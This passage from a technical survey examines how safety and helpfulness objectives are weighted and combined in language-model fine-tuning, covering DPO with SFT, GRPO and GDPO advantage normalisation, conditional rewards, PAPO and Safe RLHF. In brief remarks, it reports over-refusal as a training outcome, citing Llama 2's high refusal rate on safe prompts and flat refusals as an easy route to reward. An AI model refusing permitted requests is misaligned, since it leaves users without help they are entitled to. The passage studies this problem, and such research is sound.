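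In this example, a refusal and a preference pair therefore start with the same strength. When the margin $m_\theta$ reaches 3, DPO's strength has fallen to 0.0047, less than a tenth of the refusal's. The actual gradients may not differ by this ratio, because the refusal's gradient also shrinks with training.

A preference pair can lose most of its influence on training before the model ranks the two answers correctly. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, point out that DPO rewards improvement over the reference model, which may strongly favour the worse answer. Suppose the reference model's log-probability for the rejected answer is 40 higher than for the preferred one, and training cuts the gap to 10. With $\beta=0.1$ the margin is 3, so the loss on the pair is only 0.05 and the gradient is small. But the model is still about 22,000 times as likely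 to produce the rejected answer as the preferred one. Even a trainer who plots each objective separately can miss this, because the helpfulness loss can be low.

The standard DPO margin sums over tokens, so it tends to grow with answer length. *Limite 1B* (2026) averages over tokens instead, with $\beta=5$. This is equivalent to $\beta=0.1$ under the usual sum for 50-token answers, but $\beta=0.0125$ for 400-token answers.

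Developers who add an SFT loss to DPO handle the difference in size between the two losses in different ways. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) leaves out length normalisation in the SFT loss to keep its size consistent with the DPO loss. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) multiplies the SFT loss by a coefficient $\lambda$ and tries values from 0.01 to 0.5. At $\lambda=0.5$, the two terms are about equal at the start of training. The DPO loss always starts at 0.69, so the SFT loss must start at about 1.4. If that were a sum over a whole answer, the model would be giving the answer a probability of one in four, which is implausibly high, so the code almost certainly averages over tokens, although the formula in the paper does not. The best score on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of chat quality, came at $\lambda=0.03$, where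 the SFT term starts at about 6% of the DPO term. A trainer who wanted the SFT loss to teach refusals, rather than improve chat quality, might need a much larger coefficient.

### Sequential and alternating training

Training in two stages avoids weighting the losses against each other, but it can end far from the compromise the trainer wanted. Fernando and colleagues prove that on some datasets, a DPO stage followed by an equally long SFT stage doesn't get close to the lowest weighted loss, however long the stages are.

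Their proof uses a model with one parameter, one preference pair and one demonstration. The losses are

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=\log\left(1+e^{\theta/2+5}\right),\qquad L_{\text{SFT}}=\log\left(1+e^{-\theta/2}\right)$$

The DPO loss falls as $\theta$ decreases, and the SFT loss falls as $\theta$ increases. With equal weights, the average loss is lowest at $\theta=-5$, where both losses are 2.58. When both stages are long enough, sequential training ends at $\theta \geq 0$. At $\theta=0$, the DPO loss is 5.01 and the SFT loss is 0.69, so the average is 2.85, and it rises as $\theta$ increases further. The theorem covers every weighting, but the written proof covers only equal weights.

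In this example, every value of $\theta$ is Pareto optimal, because any change that helps one loss hurts the other. Sequential training therefore reaches the wrong compromise for the chosen weights, but it doesn't produce a model that is worse on both objectives. Fernando and colleagues illustrate that outcome with a separate toy problem in which some parameter settings are good for both losses. Sequential training swings between the optima of the two losses and misses those settings.

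They propose two alternatives, ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT. At each step, ALRIGHT updates on the DPO loss with probability $\lambda$ and on the SFT loss otherwise. MAXRIGHT measures how far each loss is above its best achievable value, which comes from a separate single-objective run. It multiplies the gaps by $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$ and updates on the objective with the larger result. Measuring both losses less often saves computation, but MAXRIGHT oscillated badly with 1,000 steps between measurements.

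Fernando and colleagues tested the methods on Llama 3 8B. The preference data came from HH-RLHF, and the demonstrations were general instructions answered by GPT-4. The first percentage in each table cell is accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The second is how often GPT-4-Turbo preferred the model's answer to one from the HH-RLHF test data. Sequential training has no $\lambda$, so its three columns show results for SFT-to-DPO training ratios of 3:1, 2:2 and 1:3.

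| Method | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 73.18 / 57.19 | 72.80 / 65.62 | 72.68 / 59.38 |
| Weighted sum | 73.45 / 81.88 | 73.40 / 84.22 | 72.29 / 88.42 |
| ALRIGHT | 74.66 / 88.28 | 72.65 / 85.78 | 75.50 / 87.34 |
| MAXRIGHT | 72.35 / 86.56 | 73.42 / 86.09 | 74.24 / 83.75 |

In Fernando and colleagues' experiments, every method of training on both losses together raised the win rate over sequential training, by 19 to 31 points. The evidence that alternating between the losses works better than a plain weighted sum is much weaker. On MMLU, ALRIGHT at $\lambda=0.5$ and MAXRIGHT at $\lambda=0.25$ both score below the weighted sum and sequential training, although the paper says its methods consistently beat these baselines. Neither the win rate nor MMLU tests whether the model refuses harmful requests.

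On the smaller Pythia 1B, sequential training favoured the SFT loss even after five times as much DPO training. ALRIGHT's models covered the range of compromises about as widely as the weighted sum's, and MAXRIGHT came closest to the best value on both losses at once. The clearest advantage of alternating was that it needed less running time and GPU use than the weighted sum. The weighted sum needed over 50% more running time and over 35% more GPU use than sequential training, because the software had to handle two different losses at every step, while ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT added little or nothing to either.

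### The same average objective, with separate gradients

ALRIGHT takes a DPO step with probability $\lambda$ and an SFT step with probability $1-\lambda$, so on average it has the same objective as the weighted sum. If the steps are small, a safety step followed by a helpfulness step moves the parameters to almost the same place as one mixed step, so alternating doesn't remove a conflict.

Alternating between the objectives from step to step makes a conflict easier to see. Each step uses only one objective's gradient, so a trainer can record the length of each gradient separately and estimate the cosine between them by comparing each gradient with the latest one from the other objective. Each step also averages the loss over its own batch, so the number of tokens in one objective's long answers no longer reduces the weight of the other's refusals. Under Adam, however, momentum still blends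 the two gradients in the update.

Choosing one gradient at random instead of averaging the two adds noise, and conflict between them increases that noise. In the earlier example, the gradients have lengths 5 and 1, a cosine of −0.3 and equal weights. The squared length of their average is 5.75, and choosing one at random adds a variance of $\tfrac14\|g_s-g_h\|^2$, which is 7.25. If the cosine were +0.3, the squared length of the average would be 7.25 and the variance would be 5.75.

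Li and colleagues trained 750-million-parameter models from scratch and found that mixed batches gave better accuracy on later tests than batches from one randomly chosen dataset. Mixed batches also did better than a fixed rotation through the datasets. This was ordinary text prediction, where a single loss covers all the data and mixing adds no overhead, so the result doesn't contradict the savings that Fernando and colleagues found.

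### Compromises that no weight selects

A common way to choose loss weights is to train several models with different weights and pick the best one. This can miss some Pareto optimal models, because they do not minimise any weighted sum of the losses.

Suppose a trainer can choose among three models. Model A gains 1 on safety and 0 on helpfulness, B gains 0 on safety and 1 on helpfulness, and C gains 0.4 on each. C is Pareto optimal, because A is worse on helpfulness and B is worse on safety. If safety has weight $w$ and helpfulness has weight $1-w$, A scores $w$, B scores $1-w$, and C always scores 0.4. Either A or B always scores at least 0.5, so C never has the highest score. A trainer who swept $w$ from 0 to 1 would see the best model switch from B to A at 0.5, and might conclude that no compromise existed.

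C lies on the wrong side of the straight line between A and B. The *Pareto front* is the set of results that Pareto optimal models achieve, and weighted sums can find only the parts of it that bulge outwards. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (Lin, Zhen and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this failure with 100 runs, using random weights, on a synthetic problem whose front bends inwards.

One alternative is Tchebycheff scalarization, described in the survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025), which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from the best possible result. If the best possible gain is 1 on each objective, A and B each fall short by 1 on one of them, while C falls short by 0.6 on both. C then wins for any safety weight between 0.375 and 0.625. MAXRIGHT follows the same rule. According to the survey, the maximum has sharp corners that slow gradient-based training. *Uncovering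 Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) also lists Tchebycheff methods among the ways to combine rewards.

A sweep can also miss good compromises when the front bulges outwards, because evenly spaced weights don't give evenly spaced models. In the earlier example of two parabolas, safety is best at $\theta=1$ and helpfulness at $\theta=-1$. If the helpfulness loss is ten times as curved as the safety loss, safety weights from 0.1 to 0.9 give values of $\theta$ between −0.98 and −0.05. Reaching the half of the range nearer the safety optimum takes a safety weight above 0.91, which is outside the sweep. *SURF* (2026) adjusts the weights adaptively to cover the front evenly.

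### What Hu and colleagues proved

Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) asked in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* when weighted sums can reach every point on the front. They studied a linear network, trained with squared error, that predicts one number for each of $k$ tasks from the same inputs. The tasks share a hidden layer of $q$ units, and each task has its own output weights.

If $q$ is at least $k$, every task can reach its lowest loss at once, so the front is a single point and any positive weights lead to it. If $q$ is smaller, the tasks compete for the shared units. Hu and colleagues worked out the two extreme cases, $q=1$ and $q=k-1$.

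For $q=1$, the test uses the best possible predictions for each task across the training data, written as one vector per task. Weighted sums reach the whole front if flipping the signs of some vectors can leave no two with a negative inner product, and otherwise they miss part of it. (Flipping a sign is harmless because a task's output weight can flip it back.) For example, three vectors that all have negative inner products with one another fail the test, because flipping one makes two of the inner products positive but leaves the third negative. For $q=k-1$, the same kind of test applies to the inverse of the matrix of inner products. The proof that the condition is necessary assumes that the front is connected and rules out certain degenerate cases, but with three tasks it needs neither assumption.

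The result also held on data from a robot arm, where a model with a single hidden unit predicted three torques. With 100,000 random weightings of the three task losses, the solutions clustered near the corners and edges of the Pareto front, where the model did well on one or two tasks at the expense of the rest. Two methods that use the separate task gradients to choose each update both found a balanced solution in the middle of the front.

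With only two tasks, the sign condition always holds, because flipping the sign of one vector makes a negative inner product positive. In this linear model, every compromise between one safety objective and one helpfulness objective would therefore be reachable. The proved failure requires at least three objectives, for example when a trainer weights several kinds of harm separately.

Large language models differ from the linear network in ways that could make the problem better or worse. Hu and colleagues also show that a wide enough nonlinear network can fit every task's training data perfectly, which again shrinks the front to a point. But their network has a separate output for each task, so it can fit contradictory labels for the same input. A language model has only one output distribution for each prompt, so it can't do this at any width. Fine-tuning also often stops long before the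 training loss reaches its minimum, and developers care about new prompts rather than training examples. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether the safety–helpfulness front of a real language model bends inwards.

Hu and colleagues' remedy, which works for any model, is to choose between two trained models at random. Picking A or B by a coin flip gives an average gain of 0.5 on each objective, better than C's 0.4. This is unattractive as a safety measure because, if A refuses every harmful request and B answers them all, someone who asks five times has a 97% chance of getting an answer.

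### Weights that adjust during training

Choosing weights by hand takes a lot of time and compute, and the best choice for one model may not carry over to another. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) found that even the relative weights of prompt and response tokens have no universally best values. Researchers have therefore looked for rules that set the weights automatically.

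Two well-known early methods, both from 2018, came from computer vision. Uncertainty weighting learns a noise level $\sigma_i$ for each task and, in its usual form for regression, minimises the sum of $L_i/(2\sigma_i^2)+\log\sigma_i$. At the best noise level, $\sigma_i^2=L_i$, so the weight is $1/(2L_i)$ and a task with a lower loss gets a higher weight. GradNorm adjusts the weights to bring the weighted gradients towards similar lengths, and gives extra weight to tasks whose losses have fallen least since the start. Lin and colleagues cite early results in which a single run with adaptive weights beat more than a hundred runs with random weights. But they note that such methods aim for balance and give the trainer no good way to choose a particular trade-off.

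*SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) gives more weight to whichever task has had the higher recent loss, which is nearly the opposite of uncertainty weighting. For a safety loss of 0.4 and a helpfulness loss of 0.9, this rule would multiply the weights by about 0.6 and 1.4, whereas uncertainty weighting would set them to 1.25 and 0.56. The report uses the rule to train SingProbe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal states to detect harmful intent, unsafe answers and factual errors.

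It is hard to say which is better, because a high loss can mean either that the model has more to learn or that the labels are noisy. *DomainPilot* (2026), which uses losses to set the data mixture for fine-tuning, leaves the problem of separating noise from difficulty to future work. If labels are as noisy as those in BeaverTails, a rule that favours high losses could keep prioritising labels that no model can predict.

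DoReMi, a 2023 method for choosing pretraining data, avoids part of this problem by comparing each loss with a reference. As *DataFlex* (2026) describes the procedure, one small model first trains on a default mixture. A second then trains with weights that rise for domains (kinds of text, such as code or encyclopedia articles) where its loss exceeds the first model's. The full-size model trains on the resulting mixture. If both small models do badly on noisy text, that text gets no extra weight. MAXRIGHT similarly compares joint training with single-objective runs, and the gap between them would show a trainer how far joint training was holding safety back.

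Weights from a small model may not suit a large one, though. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) found that the importance of each domain shifts as the amount of data grows, and that DoReMi's weights oscillate strongly during training. The paper's method uses Bayesian inference to make the weights settle faster.

Li and colleagues' method, PiKE, works on the full-size model and changes how many examples each batch takes from each dataset. It estimates which mixture will lower the total loss fastest, taking more examples from datasets with large gradients and fewer from noisy ones. In a two-parameter example with equal noise, a step size of 0.1 and one gradient twice as large as the other, the best mixture takes the whole batch from the dataset with the larger gradient. PiKE raised average accuracy by 7.1% over an equal mix in a billion-parameter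 model trained on English and Hindi, and by 3.4% over DoReMi in a 750-million-parameter model trained on six kinds of English text.

A rule like this could worsen a hidden conflict between safety and helpfulness. In the earlier worked example, the total loss fell fastest at the weighting where the safety loss rose most. PiKE's guarantee also holds only if the conflict is mild. With two objectives and 10% safety data, it covers cosines above −0.2. Li and colleagues offer a variant that aims for balanced progress across tasks, which would be the safer starting point.

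*Minibatch Selection for Language Models via Partition Matroid Constrained Gradient Matching* (Agrawal, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) keeps a fixed budget of examples for each domain and chooses which examples fill it. The method favours examples whose gradients should lower the loss on a separate validation set without duplicating one another. In fine-tuning on mathematics and molecular data, it improved results and left fewer pairs of conflicting gradients in each batch. With safety data, fewer conflicts might not be an improvement, because a method that dropped harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as the Python question, would remove the examples that teach the model to tell the two apart.

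## Adding safety and helpfulness rewards in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a weight of 0.5 on the safety reward can have full effect on one prompt and almost none on the next. This happens because a widely used training method rescales the combined reward separately for every prompt. The method is *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each prompt, it works as follows:

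1. The current model writes a group of answers, often between 4 and 16.
2. Each answer receives a score on every reward.
3. The software adds the scores, multiplied by any weights the trainer has chosen, to give each answer $j$ a total $R_j$.
4. It subtracts the group's average total and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives the answer's advantage:

$$A_j=\frac{R_j-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

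5. The update raises or lowers each answer's probability in proportion to its advantage. A clipping rule limits how much one update can gain by changing a token's probability.

Suppose a user asks about household chemicals, and the model writes three responses: a flat refusal, a careful answer about which products not to combine, and instructions for making a toxic gas. Their safety scores are 1, 1 and 0, and their helpfulness scores, out of ten, are 2, 6 and 7. The totals are 3, 7 and 7, so the advantages are −1.15, 0.58 and 0.58. GRPO therefore encourages the dangerous answer as much as the careful one. The dangerous answer loses one point on safety but makes it up on helpfulness, where the scores vary by five points.

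### What adding the rewards first throws away

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposed a method, developed at NVIDIA, that normalises each reward within the group before adding the rewards together, instead of adding them first. It then rescales the sums across the whole batch to keep their overall size stable. Before that rescaling, the three answers about chemicals get −0.56, 0.96 and −0.40. The careful answer now scores highest, and the update discourages the dangerous one.

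The main argument for GDPO is that GRPO loses information about the size of the gap between total rewards. Suppose two answers are each scored on two pass/fail rewards. If one answer fails both tests and the other passes one, the totals are 0 and 1, and GRPO's advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second answer passes both tests, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are the same. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the size of the gap, so with only two answers, any two different totals give these advantages. GDPO gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second.

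Dividing by the standard deviation can also cancel the trainer's weights. When all the answers to a prompt are equally safe, their total rewards differ only in helpfulness. Multiplying helpfulness by 0.1 or 10 then scales the differences between totals and their standard deviation by the same factor, so the advantages stay the same. Giving helpfulness a low weight therefore doesn't weaken the helpfulness updates on these prompts. GDPO applies the weights after normalising each reward, so they keep their effect within the group.

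Even with three or more answers, GRPO gives the same advantage to two answers with the same total reward. In *BalCapRLa*, a paper on image captioning, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove that if the other answers stay fixed, an answer's advantage depends only on the sum of its rewards. For example, an answer that scores 0.9 on safety and 0.1 on helpfulness gets the same advantage as one with the scores reversed.

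### Exactly opposed rewards

GDPO doesn't solve this problem when two rewards are exactly opposed. Liu, Dong and colleagues give an example with three answers, where the first reward is $r_1=(1,1,0)$ and the second is $r_2=(0,0,1)$. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives all three answers an advantage of zero. Liu, Dong and colleagues write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages here, but at equal weights it does not:

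| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reward, normalised | 0.58 | 0.58 | −1.15 |
| Second reward, normalised | −0.58 | −0.58 | 1.15 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each reward alone gives non-zero advantages, but the update uses their sum. Because $r_2=1-r_1$, the two normalised rewards are exact negatives and cancel. This happens in any group where two equally weighted rewards add up to the same total for every answer. GDPO can sometimes recover a signal when there are three or more rewards, because their standard deviations may differ.

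GRPO and GDPO break the tie differently when the weights are unequal. With weights of 0.51 on the first reward and 0.49 on the second, GRPO produces the same advantages as it would from the first reward alone. If the trainer swaps the weights, GRPO produces the second reward's advantages instead. Before the batch rescaling, GDPO produces only 2% of the higher-weighted reward's advantages, which better reflects the nearly equal weights.

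Separate normalisation therefore corrects differences in scale, but the summed advantages do not show whether two rewards were opposed or merely uninformative. To find out, a trainer would have to record each reward's advantages before adding them, which takes little extra work because the software has already computed them. These records can also help detect gradient conflict, because each reward's gradient is the sum, over the answers, of the answer's advantage under that reward times the gradient of its log-probability. If the two rewards' advantages are exact negatives, their gradients have a cosine of −1 unless both are zero. In the chemicals example the correlation between the two rewards is −0.65, so the gradients probably conflict, though their cosine also depends on how similar the answers' own gradients are.

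Small advantages are not a reliable sign of conflict under GRPO. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) points out that the variance of the total reward includes the covariance between the individual rewards, so a negative correlation reduces the standard deviation that GRPO divides by and makes the advantages larger. If two rewards have the same standard deviation and their correlation falls from 0 to −0.9, most of the difference between answers' totals cancels out. GRPO then amplifies what is left, so an answer that is a given distance above the average total gets an advantage about 3.2 times as large.

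CorrGRPO changes the denominator to depend on the correlations between rewards rather than on their scales. In code generation, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with CorrGRPO reached an average pass rate of 51.5%, compared with 47.3% for GRPO and 48.9% for GDPO. But the numerator is still the summed reward, so equal and opposite rewards cancel as before. If opposed rewards have different spreads, the denominator can be close to zero when the numerator is not, which would produce very large advantages.

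Summing rewards can also lead a model to a compromise that neither reward favours. In *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral 7B with one reward for answers of length 50 and another for answers of length 150. Standard GRPO on the average of the two produced only medium-length answers. Summing safety and helpfulness rewards could similarly produce vague, partial answers to borderline requests.

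### An easy reward that crowds out a hard one

Liu, Dong and colleagues tested GDPO on tool use, mathematics and programming, but not on safety. For tool use, they trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to call the right tools in the right format. Over five runs, the smaller model's average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO, compared with 30.2% with GRPO, and its rate of correct formatting was 80.7%, compared with 76.3%. When they used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, the model's tool accuracy was similar to ordinary GRPO's, but it never learned the format.

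The mathematics experiments are more relevant to a hidden trade-off. The model received one reward for correct answers and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The first percentage in each cell below is accuracy on AIME, a difficult American school competition, and the second is the share of answers over the limit.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8 / 91.5 | 23.1 / 10.8 | 29.4 / 6.5 |
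| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4 / 85.6 | 50.2 / 2.1 | 53.1 / 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7 / 71.3 | 54.6 / 2.5 | 56.9 / 0.1 |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures, but every model finished with lower AIME accuracy than it started with. GRPO was slightly more accurate than GDPO on some other mathematics tests.

In the smallest model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while the correctness reward fell. The total reward could easily have risen throughout. Correctness later recovered and rose above its earlier level with GDPO, but with GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps, even though the length reward was still almost perfect.

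Lowering the weight on the easier reward had surprisingly little effect. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with the weight on correctness fixed at 1 and reduced the weight on length, the easier reward, to 0.75 and 0.5. The share of overlong AIME answers changed by less than half a percentage point under GRPO and by at most 1.3 points under GDPO. They conclude that a model often maximises the easier reward whatever the weights. In their own results, however, a weight of 0.25 clearly loosened the length limit. The small effect of the other reductions under GRPO may be partly because the weights cancel out on prompts where every answer is right or every answer is wrong. That can't be the whole explanation, since GDPO's results were similar.

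Refusal may be a similarly easy way to get reward, since a flat refusal can score very well on safety. If so, lowering the safety weight modestly might do little to reduce over-refusal.

### A test with safety and helpfulness rewards

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD²PO*, compared GRPO and GDPO on rewards for usefulness and harmlessness. They trained two models on general instructions and scored them on three sets of prompts with the same reward models used in training. For Qwen2.5-7B, GDPO improved both scores on every set and averaged 5.60 overall, compared with 5.43 for GRPO. For Llama 3.2 3B, GDPO scored higher on usefulness but lower on harmlessness on all three sets, so the average hardly changed, at 5.756 for GRPO and 5.760 for GDPO.

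They also measured how often an answer's two advantages had opposite signs. On the tool-use tasks, the timing of these disagreements varied by model, and for some models they were concentrated early in training. When the two rewards were for usefulness and harmlessness, the disagreements persisted throughout training. However, the advantages from two unrelated rewards would have opposite signs about half the time by chance, so persistent disagreement does not show that the two aims are fundamentally opposed.

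One proposed remedy is to remove answers whose safety and helpfulness advantages conflict. The stricter version drops any answer whose two advantages have opposite signs, and the milder version drops only those whose advantages mostly cancel out. Both also reduce the update on prompts where many answers were dropped. The stricter version scored highest overall on both models, at 5.81 for Llama and 5.70 for Qwen.

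This rule is questionable for safety training. In the chemicals example, the dangerous answer scores below average on safety and above average on helpfulness, so the filter removes it, and the update no longer directly discourages an answer that is harmful *because* it is useful. The higher harmlessness scores suggest that this did little damage on these prompts, but most of the training prompts were probably benign.

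### Gradients of very different lengths

Tasks whose advantages are on the same scale can still have gradients on different scales. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, using GRPO on Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B. None of their tasks involved safety. One set of experiments mixed programming, a number puzzle, mathematics and financial questions, and the other mixed two collections of hard mathematics problems with basic arithmetic. Each batch sampled the tasks in its mixture with equal probability.

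The squared length of the programming gradient was up to 15 times that of the mathematics gradient, and in the second mixture the squared length of the arithmetic gradient was up to 33 times that of the others. The lengths therefore differed by factors of up to 3.9 and 5.7. If a helpfulness gradient were 5.7 times as long as a safety gradient, a small step that weighted the two equally would raise the safety loss whenever the cosine between them was below about −0.17.

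Noise makes a batch gradient look longer than the true gradient. To correct for this when measuring these lengths, Wu and colleagues split each batch in two and took the inner product of the two halves' gradients, so that independent noise cancels on average. To save computation, they used only the last attention block, one of the model's layers, as a stand-in for the whole model.

Wu and colleagues found no match across tasks between gradient size and the rise in training reward. Such a match might have made large gradients acceptable, because they would have belonged to the tasks with the most to learn. Programming had the largest gradient in the first mixture but one of the smallest gains. Arithmetic was improving little by the middle of training, but its gradient still dominated. When they drew more examples from tasks with larger gradients, average accuracy fell in five of the six comparisons,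 including from 69.7% to 66.0% for Qwen2.5-7B on the three mathematics tasks.

The size of the advantages did not explain the imbalance either. Within one task, larger advantages usually came with larger gradients, but an advantage of the same size produced a much larger gradient on financial questions than on mathematics. Reward levels and the lengths of prompts and answers also failed to explain the imbalance. Wu and colleagues attribute it to inherent differences between tasks but do not identify those differences.

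This result applies most directly when safety and helpfulness have separate prompts, as in HH-RLHF. If both rewards score the same answers, the two gradients combine the same per-answer terms and differ only in the advantages that weight them, which may reduce the imbalance. GAPO, which balances the gradients of different rewards, adjusts gradient length directly.

### Helpfulness that counts only when the answer is safe

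When the final advantage is a sum, enough helpfulness can offset an unsafe answer. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains caregiver agents with five rewards, one of them for safety, makes this criticism of GDPO. The paper notes that a conversation with a safety violation can still receive a positive total advantage.

Separate normalisation gives the least protection on prompts where the model is most often unsafe. If one answer out of 16 is unsafe, its normalised safety advantage is −3.75. That is the largest negative value possible in a group of that size, so a single helpfulness reward of equal weight can at most cancel it. If eight of the 16 are unsafe, each gets only −0.97, which an above-average helpfulness score can easily outweigh.

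One solution is to count helpfulness only when the safety score reaches a threshold. Liu, Dong and colleagues tested this kind of *conditional reward* on mathematics, giving the length reward only to correct answers. With GDPO, the condition raised DeepSeek-R1-7B's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, compared with 55.4% before training, but overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Changing the weight on the length reward also began to have a steady effect, which suggests the condition had removed the easy way of earning reward.

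Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI multiply the two scores, which is the same as a conditional reward if safety is either 0 or 1. Their training also penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity. With multiplication alone, a safe refusal with a helpfulness score of zero gets no more reward than a dangerous answer. OpenAI avoids this by crediting refusals for indirect help. In production, the GPT-5 models trained this way were safer on dual-use prompts and substantially more helpful than o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse. The models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

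Meta used a different rule to switch between rewards for *Llama 2* (2023). It trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, since a single model may not score both well. During reinforcement learning, Meta used the safety score as the reward if the prompt was tagged as a safety prompt or if the answer's safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it used the helpfulness score.

The reward never added the safety and helpfulness scores together, so helpfulness could not raise the reward of an answer that the safety model had flagged. On an ordinary prompt, however, making an answer safer did not increase its reward once its safety score passed 0.15. On a tagged prompt, being unhelpful did not lower a refusal's reward, which may have contributed to the Llama 2 chat model's high refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts.

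### Keeping safety first without a threshold

*Primary Advantage Policy Optimization* (PAPO) replaces the threshold with a gradual rule. Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, normalise a primary and an auxiliary reward separately. If the two advantages have the same sign, the method adds them, with a weight $\alpha$ on the auxiliary one. If the signs differ, it shrinks the primary advantage:

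$$A=A_{\text{pri}}\left[1-\tanh\left(\frac{\alpha|A_{\text{aux}}|}{|A_{\text{pri}}|}\right)\right]$$

The published formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator. Because tanh rises from 0 towards 1, the bracket is always positive, so an auxiliary advantage of any size can weaken the primary advantage but not reverse it. The method then centres and rescales the results within the group. This can change the sign of an answer's advantage, but it preserves the order, so an answer with a negative primary advantage can't rank above one with a positive primary advantage.

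The chemicals example shows how the rules differ. Here safety is the primary reward, both rewards have a weight of 1, and the GDPO and GD²PO rows omit any rescaling across the batch.

| Method | Refusal | Careful answer | Dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −1.15 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| GDPO | −0.56 | 0.96 | −0.40 |
| GD²PO, strict filter | 0 | 0.32 | 0 |
| GDPO, conditional helpfulness | 0.36 | 1.67 | −2.03 |
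| PAPO | −0.19 | 1.08 | −0.89 |

GDPO discourages the refusal more than the dangerous answer. The conditional reward and PAPO both put the dangerous answer last.

Yuan, Diao and colleagues object that a threshold discards useful distinctions among answers that fail the primary test. This is a fair criticism in mathematics, where a short wrong answer may be better than a long one. For safety, keeping those distinctions can be harmful. PAPO penalises the more helpful of two equally dangerous answers less, but if both give instructions for making a toxic gas, the more helpful one is worse. A threshold avoids this by setting the helpfulness reward to zero for both.

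With correctness as the primary reward and length as the auxiliary one, PAPO raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on six mathematics tests from 53.4% to 59.9%, while GRPO lowered it to 51.0% and GDPO to 50.9%. Some of the tests are very small, though. AIME has 30 questions a year, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points.

Yuan, Diao and colleagues also trained two models that read both images and text, with safety as the primary reward and helpfulness as the auxiliary one. They report better safety and strong helpfulness for both models. These results are more relevant to language model safety than the mathematics results, but the safety guarantee covers only how answers within a group are ranked by the safety reward. If that reward scores a dangerous answer as safe, PAPO will reinforce it.

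### A limit on average harm

*Safe RLHF* (2023) sets a limit on harm and maximises helpfulness within it. A reward model $r$ scores helpfulness, and a separate cost model $c$ scores harmfulness. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes out the problem, training maximises the expected reward subject to an expected cost of at most $d$. The Lagrangian method turns this into a single objective,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)-\lambda\,(c(x,y)-d)\right]$$

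where the multiplier $\lambda$ is a weight on harm that changes during training. It rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version for models that also read images, estimates the cost with a moving average and divides the objective by $1+\lambda$. If $\lambda$ reaches 3, harm has three quarters of the total weight and helpfulness has one quarter.

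Unlike a fixed weight, the multiplier $\lambda$ can reveal a hidden trade-off. If $\lambda$ settles near zero during training, the limit reduces helpfulness little, if at all. If $\lambda$ settles well above zero, its value estimates how much reward the model would lose under a slightly stricter limit.

The BeaverTails paper, by Ji and colleagues, reported an early test of the method on Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model. Responses became safer and more helpful, as measured by the project's own cost and reward models. *Safe RLHF* also compared the changing multiplier with a range of fixed weights. Extreme weights improved one objective but worsened the other, and moderate weights gave smaller improvements than the changing multiplier.

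That comparison leaves open whether fixed weights could reach the same compromise. If training could choose any probabilities for the answers, expected reward and expected cost would both be linear in those probabilities. For any achievable limit on expected cost, there would then be a fixed weight under which the constrained solution scores as well as any other. The changing multiplier's clearest advantage is that it searches for this weight in a single run. A finer sweep of fixed weights might have closed some of the gap, though changing the weight during training could also lead the model along a better path.

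A limit on *average* cost can hide harmful answers. Suppose positive costs mean harmful answers and the limit is zero. If 95 answers have a cost of −1 and five have a cost of 10, the average is −0.45, so the model meets the limit despite giving five seriously harmful answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) says that *Safe RLHF* doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model will meet even the average limit, and proposes a test whose result holds with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) says that RAD, another follow-up, constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average.

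GRPO's normalisation can also weaken the multiplier. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that combining reward and cost before normalising makes the effective multiplier $\lambda$ times the standard deviation of the cost, divided by that of the combined score. When violations are rare, the cost has a small standard deviation, so the penalty shrinks relative to a helpfulness reward that varies widely. Raising $\lambda$ also changes the denominator, and therefore the influence of every other reward. Girgis and colleagues avoid this by normalising each part separately, as GDPO does, before applying the multipliers. In a simple grid world, a driving benchmark and a mathematics task, this kept the models closer to their limits with equal or better task performance.

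## Interference inside jointly trained reward models

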